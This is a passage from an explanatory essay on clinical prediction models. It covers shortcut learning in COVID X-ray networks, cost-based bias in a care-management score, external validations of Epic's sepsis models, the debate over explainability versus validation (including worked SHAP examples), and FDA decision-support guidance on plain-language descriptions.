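DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) even in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. They conclude that developers should examine models with explanation tools before clinical use, though not everyone agrees.

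Researchers later built tools to check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an early open dataset made by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the shortcuts the detector tests for, so a dataset could pass and still contain telltale markers.

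The warning missing from the descriptions of these models was: "All images with COVID-19 come from one set of sources and all images without it from another, so nobody knows how well the model separates the two groups within a single hospital." The developers could have written it from the start, since they had assembled the data themselves. DeGrave and colleagues worked out from the publications how others had combined their sources, so the facts were available to a specialist, but a clinician would have needed to be told that the model's performance within a single hospital was unknown.

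### Cost as a stand-in for need

Some health systems run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use a risk score to choose whom to enrol. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial score and found that Black patients were less likely to be enrolled than equally ill white patients.

The score predicted a patient's future healthcare costs, which its developers used as a measurable substitute for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that this substitute failed because white patients had better access to care, and therefore higher costs, than Black patients with the same illnesses. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias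 would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes, so comparing predicted with actual costs would have revealed nothing wrong in either group. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validation would have passed the model for this reason. The fault appeared only when researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were, which the model was not designed to predict. Listing the inputs behind a patient's score wouldn't have helped much either, because the list would have explained the patient's predicted cost, not how ill the patient was.

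Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). They cautioned that they had studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The 2025 work on racial biases tested a way to catch the problem earlier. Using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, its method could show which of three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs or the number of active chronic conditions) would produce the least bias.

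Before fitting the model, the developers could have written a one-sentence warning for users, because they had already chosen the target: "The score predicts how much a patient's care will cost, not how ill the patient is." This would not have been enough for every reader, because a programme manager would still have had to realise that care for equally ill people can cost different amounts. The developers may not have realised this themselves.

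The ward model also has a proxy target, because transfer to intensive care depends on both the patient's condition and whether a bed is free. A hospital in the training data that was often short of beds would have recorded fewer transfers among equally sick patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, fitted on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Someone with the weights could in principle have followed its calculation, so it was opaque mainly because it was proprietary.

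In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and other company-reported data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

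These percentages work out to about 840 correct alerts, 6,100 false ones and 1,700 missed cases. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of hospitalized patients and caught few cases that clinicians had missed. It also said the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, mistaking the AUROC for accuracy. The model classified roughly 80% of hospitalizations correctly.

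Part of the disagreement with Epic comes from how the company defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to give the doctor new information.

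Results varied widely at other hospitals, so neither the Michigan figure nor Epic's applies everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

In 2018, Epic could have stated that its model predicted sepsis as recorded in billing codes and used antibiotic orders as an input, so some alerts might follow treatment. It could also have said that the model's performance at a new hospital was unknown. Nobody had yet measured the AUROC at Michigan, which turned out to be 0.63, so Epic could not have reported that figure.

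### The revised Epic model in 2026

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, like eCARTv5, and each hospital can adjust the parameters using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after the new model went live. They set the threshold separately at each system to give a sensitivity of 60%.

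| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new model did better at every site than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. It also performed well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent researchers' results. This is an improvement on 2021.

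But the thresholds vary widely. A score of 14 at Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or give far more false alerts than it expected. Alerts also remain frequent. When the researchers judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, hospitals had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case.

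The last column of the table concerns patients left out of the sensitivity figures. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if no complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan they were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as patients without a usable warning lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699 = 0.42). At Emory it falls to 54%. The exclusion is reasonable, because hardly any model could warn usefully about someone who already has sepsis on arrival, but a hospital would be wrong to read the 60% as a share of all its sepsis patients.

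Epic knew of this limit and could state it: "The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a complete blood count is available." The number of sepsis cases the limit excludes at a given hospital depends on how quickly staff there draw and process blood, so Epic could not state that number.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not determine how it performs without that adjustment. They also did not study whether it saves lives. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

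### Four kinds of fault

The cases fall into four groups, which differ in whether an ordinary test would have revealed the fault. An ordinary test uses held-out records, which come from the same source as the training data but which the developers kept out of training.

| Fault | Cases | Result on held-out records | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Care-management score | Looks good | Comparing scores with what the decision really depends on |
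| Confounded training data | Asthma and pneumonia; both kinds of X-ray model | Looks good, sometimes better than it should | A readable model, edited inputs, or data with the confounder balanced |
| Untested population | First-hour sepsis patients under the revised Epic model | No result | Counting the patients the test left out |
| Performance that did not transfer | First Epic model at Michigan | Doesn't answer the question | A test at the hospital that will use the model |

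Training data are confounded when something other than the condition of interest, such as the treatment or the hospital, varies along with the outcome. Some cases belong in more than one row. The first Epic model had a questionable target as well as poor performance at Michigan, and the pneumonia X-ray model did worse in Indiana because its training data were confounded. The asthma case could also count as a wrong target. The model predicted death after treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needed to know the risk without treatment.

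Developers choose the target, the data sources and the patients to exclude, so they can describe them before anyone uses the model. They have to investigate how confounding affects the model and how well it performs at other hospitals, and if they haven't, they have no findings to report. The ward model's developers may not know whether their model can distinguish between its three training hospitals. They can still state that nobody has checked, and give the event rate at each hospital so that others can judge how much it might matter if the model can distinguish between them.

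## Must a model be explainable, or is validation enough?

When the ward model gives an alert for a patient who looks well, the nurse can ask why this patient's score is high and how often such alerts are right. Writers on medical AI disagree about whether she needs both answers before she acts.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out the two main views. On the Explanation View, a clinician may rely on a black-box output only if she has an after-the-fact explanation of why the model produced it. On the Validation View, she may rely on it if the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Some writers want developers to avoid the problem by building interpretable models. Others argue that after-the-fact explanations mislead clinicians, so they rely on validation instead.

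Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, searched six databases in May 2024 and found 34 publications that argue for or against a need for explanation. The publications span six years and show no consensus or trend towards one. Some of the dispute is about values, such as what a doctor owes a patient. The rest depends on evidence about whether explanations describe the model correctly, whether they help clinicians catch its errors, and how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

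### Reasons for clinicians and patients

The case for explanation is that validated models still make mistakes, and a doctor who disagrees with a model has to decide which of them is wrong. The model's overall error rate doesn't settle that for an individual patient. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that she can judge better if she sees which inputs produced the output and whether they make clinical sense. They expect this to help mainly with systematic errors, such as those affecting patients poorly represented in the training data, because random errors are much harder to spot.

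Explainability also matters for responsibility. Amann and colleagues worry about defensive medicine, in which doctors follow a model because they could not justify overruling it. They conclude that performance alone is enough only where nobody can provide an explanation.

Patients may also need reasons. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can say that the model is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives, so they have little to discuss. Amann and colleagues also point out that a model may be designed to increase survival when the patient cares more about reducing suffering. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated model, but asks for more than validation when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

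Blackman and Veerapen are unconvinced by the argument from consent. Patients routinely consent to treatment for illnesses of unknown cause, and they found no objection to this in the literature they reviewed. They also argue that a doctor who has other knowledge to combine with the output can explain her own reasoning to the patient without an explanation from the model, while a doctor who has no such knowledge can't assess the model's explanation anyway.

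The dilemma overlooks the common case where the clinician knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the ward model's explanation shows that a breathing rate of 40 raised the score, and the nurse knows that someone typed 40 instead of 14. She can discount the alert without understanding the model. This is a good reason to show her the inputs, which requires much less than a full account of how the model produced the score.

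For consent, Amann and colleagues say physicians should at least be able to tell patients what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A system description can supply all of that without explaining individual cases. Amann and colleagues also compare AI with laboratory tests, where doctors know how a test works in general but can't explain an individual result, and accept that general knowledge may be enough for some lower-risk uses.

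### Is a validated model like a drug?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Hatherley and colleagues trace the best-known use of these examples to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. He held that doctors know too little about the causes of disease to insist on explanations, and that patients care more whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. A less accurate model means missed diagnoses, and London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance of some benefit that makes up for those missed diagnoses.

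A convincing explanation can also lead to harmful treatment. Dopamine makes patients pass more urine, so physicians used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury. Randomised trials then linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, use the case to show that even a treatment based on sound physiology needs testing. They think accuracy is usually enough to justify a decision about today's patient, but that research into causes will improve the care of future patients.

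The drug analogy shows that medicine can justify a treatment without knowing its mechanism, but it gives less support to the way developers usually validate models. A drug trial typically compares outcomes for people who received the drug with outcomes for people who did not. The ward model's sensitivity of 60% comes from comparing its scores with patients' outcomes, which is more like showing that a drug lowers a blood marker than showing that patients live longer. To meet the drug standard, the hospital would have to compare deaths on wards with and without the alerts. Hatherley and colleagues note that even very accurate medical models have little evidence of this kind.

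A trial also provides evidence only about the people who took part. Doctors use judgement to extend the result to older or sicker patients. They have some basis for this because drugs act on human bodies, which work in much the same way everywhere, but a model acts on records and images, which differ between hospitals. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic's example of a model for diabetic eye disease that did better than expert ophthalmologists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

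Another difference, according to Pierce and colleagues, is that aspirin's mechanism stays constant while many black-box algorithms change as they receive new information. This applies only to models that someone updates, since a model with frozen parameters also stays constant. But even a frozen model's performance can change when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts recording vital signs more often, and neither would alter the effect of aspirin.

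Blackman and Veerapen reply that failure in a new setting reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data. They argue that a clinician can learn about both from open documentation, and that a wrong output may come with a plausible explanation anyway. They are right that explaining individual cases would not have fixed the lighting. But their reply assumes that the documentation exists. They make the same assumption in their example of a doctor who hesitates to prescribe lithium because the trials included few people like her patient. They say she can compare the patient with a model's training data in the same way, but she can do so only if the developer has published what those data contain.

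The analogy therefore supports using an opaque model for the task and setting in which it has been tested. London reached much the same conclusion and recommended that regulators limit machine learning to specific tasks with empirically validated accuracy, which Pierce and colleagues endorse. London applied this to the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. In his view, the model was correct about their risk under usual care and wrong only for a decision it could not support.

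### What a case explanation calculates

If clinicians do need reasons, software has to produce them. One common method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the inputs. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* explains that the software runs the trained model with different sets of inputs and calculates how much each input contributes on average.

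Suppose a model has only two inputs, breathing rate and the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving. Its predicted risk averages 2% but is 14% for one patient. To find out what the model would give without one input, the software replaces that input with values from other patients and averages the model's outputs.

| Inputs taken from this patient | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
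| Breathing rate only | 6% |
| Oxygen only | 4% |
| Both | 14% |

Breathing rate adds 4 points if the software includes it before oxygen (from 2% to 6%) and 10 points if it includes it afterwards (from 4% to 14%). Oxygen adds 2 points or 8. SHAP averages over the two orders:

breathing rate: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points

oxygen: (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points

The contributions add up to the score, since 2 + 7 + 5 = 14. The nurse's screen would show them as two bars, a longer one for breathing rate and a shorter one for oxygen.

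The arithmetic is exact, but the bars are easy to misread. The nurse might subtract 5 from 14 and conclude that the patient's risk would be 9% without the oxygen reading, when the table gives 6%. The bars don't show that, in this model, the two readings together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Another method, occlusion, removes one input at a time from the complete set. For the same patient, it gives 10 points to breathing rate and 8 to oxygen, which add up to 18 even though the rise was only 12. The methods define "contribution" differently, so neither answer is wrong, but a nurse who saw both would reasonably wonder which to believe. The real ward model would also take far more work to explain. Its 24 inputs can form 2^24 sets, or about 16.8 million, so software has to estimate the averages or use shortcuts that suit the type of model.

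The bars show how each input affects the model's score, not how it affects the patient's body. For example, turning down the oxygen might lower the score, but it might also kill the patient.

### When explanations mislead

For images, the usual case explanation is a saliency map, also called a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change. Maps from some methods did change, but others, including those from guided backpropagation, stayed much the same and resembled the output of a program that traces edges.

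A map of that kind could easily mislead a radiologist, because it would outline the heart and ribs clearly whether the network had learned to recognise pneumonia or had learned nothing. The experiment counts against particular methods, not all saliency maps, but a clinician cannot tell from a map whether the method that produced it would pass.

Even a faithful saliency map shows only which area affected the model's output, not what about that area mattered. Holm describes this problem, which critics call the interpretability gap. The clinician has to fill in what is missing, and will probably assume that the model relied on whatever she would have noticed herself. Holm thinks that adding text to the map could narrow the gap.

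Charts of inputs may have a similar effect. In the interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians strongly supported SHAP, and many said that its explanations fitted their clinical experience. One was pleased that the chart ranked a particular blood test first, as they would have guessed. Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Agreement with a clinician's expectations is some evidence that a model uses sensible inputs, but poor evidence that it is right about a given patient, because it can use all the expected inputs and still be wrong.

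According to Holm and to Hatherley and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) conclude that clinicians should not use these explanations to justify individual decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues call instead for rigorous validation in many populations, with proof that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disadvantaged. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* covers a similar argument by the philosopher and lawyer Boris Babic and his colleagues, who stress that the decision comes from the opaque model, not from the readable approximation. Hatherley and colleagues add that explaining how a model reached an output does not in itself give a reason to think the output is correct.

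Critics of using explanations at the bedside can still value them in research, because a researcher can test an explanation with an experiment and a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, treated saliency maps as a clue and ran an experiment to test the role of the left-right markers on X-rays.

Defenders reply that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Holm compares explanation methods with the ideal gas law, which simplifies the behaviour of real gases but still helps people understand them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve users' working knowledge of a black box, help clinicians justify decisions and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The comparison is a good one, but physicists know at what pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, and nobody gives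 the nurse equivalent information about the chart on her screen. Holm himself says that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. For other patients, they saw the output of either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

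| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so there may be no effect. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians with explanations would be about four points less accurate than with no AI. The model's errors were systematic, the kind that Amann and colleagues expected explanations to expose.

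The clinicians worked from written cases rather than treating patients, and they had no time to learn how the model behaved. The result also applies only to heat maps. A list of inputs with "age" at the top might have exposed the bias more clearly.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect by tracking the eyes of 19 intensive-care physicians during simulated cases. The physicians saw both safe and unsafe AI recommendations, with four types of explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that they looked significantly longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look noticeably longer at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong without turning to the explanation to find out what. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also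 did not correlate with how much attention they gave them. The sample was small and gaze is only a rough measure of thought, but the lack of correlation is a reason not to rely on questionnaires.

Many studies measure outcomes other than errors, such as acceptance and usability. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three displays: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when they had the clinical interpretation. They also gave that display the highest average usability rating, 73 out of 100, compared with 69 for SHAP without the interpretation and 60 for the result alone.

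The experiment used a measure called weight of advice, which is usually calculated as

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees the ward model's 30% and settles on 20%, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the nurse moved halfway to the model's estimate. The value is 0.5 whether the true risk is 30% or 5%. An explanation that persuaded nurses to adopt every estimate, right or wrong, would score 1. Greater acceptance is good only when the advice is good, so a rise in acceptance can't show whether an explanation makes patients safer.

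An explanation's format may matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments in which members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted occlusion explanations more than SHAP explanations. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for format. Only occlusion presented as text was rated higher than SHAP presented as a chart, which suggests that the preference was mainly for text.

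In a qualitative study, Rahman (2026) finds that explanations are critical for clinicians' initial trust in a tool but matter less as they gain experience with it. This is reassuring if clinicians learn from experience when the tool fails, but on a ward where four in five alerts are false, they may learn to ignore it instead.

On the evidence so far, explanations make clinicians more willing to accept advice, and may slightly improve their decisions when the model is sound. No experiment described here shows that explanations reliably keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, also describe the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as poorly understood. A hospital should not count a case explanation as a safeguard until someone has tested it on the people who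 will use it, including on cases where the model's output is wrong.

### What does an interpretable model cost?

Because explanations of black-box models can be faulty, Rudin recommends using models that people can understand without them. As Hatherley and colleagues present her argument, simple models can often match deep neural networks when the data are structured and the inputs have natural meanings, as is usually the case with medical records. Developers who can read a model also notice problems in their data and fix them in the next version, so interpretability may eventually increase accuracy. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable model does as well.

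Many people think that explainable models tend to be less accurate. When the US defence research agency DARPA launched its programme on explainable AI in 2016, it described an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Even Amann and colleagues, who want explanations, think that traditional readable methods are less accurate for many uses. Pneumonia research from the 1990s supports this view, because its neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression is only one kind of interpretable model, and the curves that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to pneumonia data are more flexible and still readable.

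Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that the best interpretable model can at most equal the best model of any kind, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. This is true, but as they acknowledge, it applies to whole classes of models and not to any particular pair. It doesn't help a hospital much, because developers never find the best possible model. They fit the models they have to limited data, and a very flexible model can learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere, as the pneumonia X-ray networks did when they learned patterns tied to particular hospitals.

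Claims that interpretability does not reduce performance also need careful reading. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin and concludes that its results show no necessary loss of performance. But it uses SHAP to make the model's predictions understandable, and SHAP is an after-the-fact method of the kind she opposes. A model with a SHAP chart attached is not interpretable in her sense, so its accuracy can't show whether an interpretable model would perform as well.

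Hatherley and colleagues go further than Rudin, arguing that a less accurate interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients because an output helps only if clinicians act on it. Experts tend to reject algorithms they find opaque, even ones that have performed well. Some users may not need the highest accuracy either. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves.

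The ward model's figures illustrate when this argument holds. The model gives 12 correct alerts per 1,000 cases. Suppose a readable points score with the same specificity gives 11. If nurses act on 90% of correct alerts from the readable score but only 75% of those from the black box, they respond to about 10 events with the readable score and 9 with the black box. They respond to more events with the readable score whenever they act on the black box's correct alerts less than 11/12 (about 92%) as often as on the readable score's. If they act on both equally often, they respond to more events with the black box.

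These response rates are invented, and a trial would have to measure the real ones. It would also have to count responses to false alerts, because nurses who find the readable score more convincing may also act on more of its mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues say it will often be uncertain in advance whether an interpretable model will do better, and they accept that black boxes could bring medicine substantial benefits.

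Rudin's test is hard to apply literally, since nobody can prove that every interpretable model would do worse than the black box. A developer could still fit a good interpretable model to the same data, test both models on the same patients and publish both results. A hospital could then decide whether the difference in performance is worth the loss of interpretability.

### Validated for what, and on whom?

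Whether or not a hospital requires a model to be explainable, it has to know exactly what the model predicts, and the name of a disease may not be precise enough. Pierce and colleagues describe a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. Most of the models were described as using the same international definition, but most interpretations of that definition left out urine output, its strongest indicator of how the patient will fare.

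Developers who follow the same definition of acute kidney injury can still program it differently. "Patient weight" may be the measured weight, an estimate or an ideal weight for the patient's age and sex. Low urine output "during 12 hours" may mean low in each of 12 consecutive hours or low in total over the 12 hours. Pierce and colleagues report that such choices substantially change the meaning of the label, so two models validated for the condition may identify different patients.

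A SHAP chart would not reveal whether two models with the same label predict the same outcome, because it would list the inputs behind a score without defining what the score predicts. A points table would have the same gap, even though a nurse could add up every point. A randomised trial might show that alerts from one model help patients, but a doctor would not know whether the result applied to another model with the same label. For each model, the developer would have to state the outcome definition as programmed, the patients and hospitals in the test, and the alert threshold and equipment used.

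## What should a plain-language description say?

Hospital staff cannot judge whether a validated model suits their patients unless the developer tells them, in words they understand, what the model predicts, where it came from and how well it did in tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists what clinicians need to know in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace the 6 January version. The FDA wrote the list to answer a legal question, which determines how much a developer gains by following it.

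### Which software escapes regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
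3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, and the FDA can regulate it. If it meets all four, the FDA does not regulate it as a device, because the clinician is supposed to be able to check it herself. She can do that only with what the developer has told her, and no FDA reviewer has to approve that information first. The fourth criterion therefore makes a good description a partial substitute for regulation.

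The guidance isn't binding, and developers may find other ways to meet the fourth criterion, but it is the FDA's current position. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a commentary on a later discussion paper, still treats the guidance as current.

### What the clinician needs to know

A description should start by stating what the software is for, which professional will use it and for which patients. This statement of intended use determines what counts as misuse. The ward model's developers want its scores to get a nurse to look at a patient sooner. A manager who used the same scores to decide which wards could run with fewer nurses would be using the model for something nobody had tested.

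The FDA also recommends that developers identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be. Most clinicians would guess that the ward model uses the breathing rate, but they couldn't guess how it handles a rate that somebody estimated at a glance or a blood result from two days ago. Even a simple input can be ambiguous. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for software that does count as a device, notes that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other what the patient reported.

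The description only has to summarize the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user. The FDA's examples of approaches include expert panels, statistical modelling and AI techniques, so a developer can use a learned model and still qualify for the exemption.

The description should cover the data and test results in more detail. A clinician should be able to tell whether the patients in the data resemble her own in their illnesses, sex, ethnicity and place of treatment, and whether the developers tested the model on data they had not used to build it. She should also be able to see for which groups its performance is untested or highly variable, because a single overall figure doesn't show this.

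The last item on the list changes with every patient. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and any problems with the data, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It shows the patient's average step count beside that of similar patients, along with the number of days that have no count. A doctor who sees that a week of counts is missing can judge how much weight to give the suggestion.

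Another of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the fourth criterion. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling covers the purpose, the user, the patients and the outputs, and the doctor has plenty of time to read it. But she can't find out which parts of the medical record the software uses, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. She also lacks details such as how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. Without those details, she can't tell whether the results apply to her patients.

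The FDA does not accept software's complexity or trade-secret status as a reason for leaving out the plain-language background, though developers sometimes raise these objections.

The FDA also warns against giving clinicians too much information. It wants the details that matter most for the decision to come first, with more available as appropriate, and says developers may need to test whether users can cope with the amount presented.

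### Why a good description does not exempt an urgent alert

The ward model can't meet the fourth criterion, however well its developers describe it. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A nurse may follow a wrong alert or do nothing because no alert came, and the agency expects such errors to increase when nurses have to act quickly.

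Some of the FDA's examples resemble the ward model. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration and alerts a clinician is a device, and so is software that raises an alarm for sepsis. How far ahead the software predicts also matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the agency will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

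The FDA used to consider urgency under both the third and fourth criteria. In January it dropped urgency from the third but kept it in the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA webinar slides (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The reissue of 29 January was a minor correction that deleted a leftover reference.

So the ward model's developers can't use the list to avoid regulation. They should follow it anyway, because a nurse won't have time to study the model at three in the morning and needs to learn its error rates beforehand. They should write the description mainly for training sessions and purchasing committees, and limit the alert itself to what the nurse can use at that moment. US certification rules for health-record software and the EU's AI Act impose separate disclosure requirements.

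### How much of the model's logic to explain

Regulators have not settled on how far a developer must explain individual outputs. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for devices that use machine learning. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) defines a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result. The three regulators think developers should share this information "when available" and when it is easy to understand. They are stricter about gaps, and count it as good practice to disclose known biases, patients who are poorly represented in the data, and situations where the inputs won't match the data used for development.

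A black-box model can comply with these principles without explaining individual cases. Its compliance with the decision-support guidance is more doubtful. The FDA states in that guidance that a clear view of how the logic applied to the patient will help a clinician understand a recommendation. One of its three complaints about the mammogram software was that the doctor couldn't see the key variables, but it doesn't say whether the software would have failed for that omission alone.

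| | Decision-support guidance (2026) | Joint principles (2024) | Draft device guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Advice that the developer wants to keep outside the device definition | Medical devices that use machine learning | AI-enabled devices that need the FDA's authorisation |
| Reasons for one output | Relevant facts about the patient and, ideally, how the logic applied | The logic, when available and easily understood | Optional, but the developer should test explanation tools on users |
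| Language | Plain | Plain or technical, depending on the reader | At a reading level that suits the user |

The difference makes sense given who checks the software. If the FDA doesn't review it, the clinician is the only check, so she needs reasons for its output. If the FDA reviews it, the developer has to submit evidence of performance, and reasons matter less. Roughly, the agency applies Holm's Explanation View to exempt software and his Validation View to devices. In its draft for devices, the agency also cautions that explanation tools could "significantly mislead users" if developers don't design and validate them well.

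A plain-language description should state whether the model's individual outputs come with reasons and, if they do, what those reasons can't show.

### From model cards to a regulator's template

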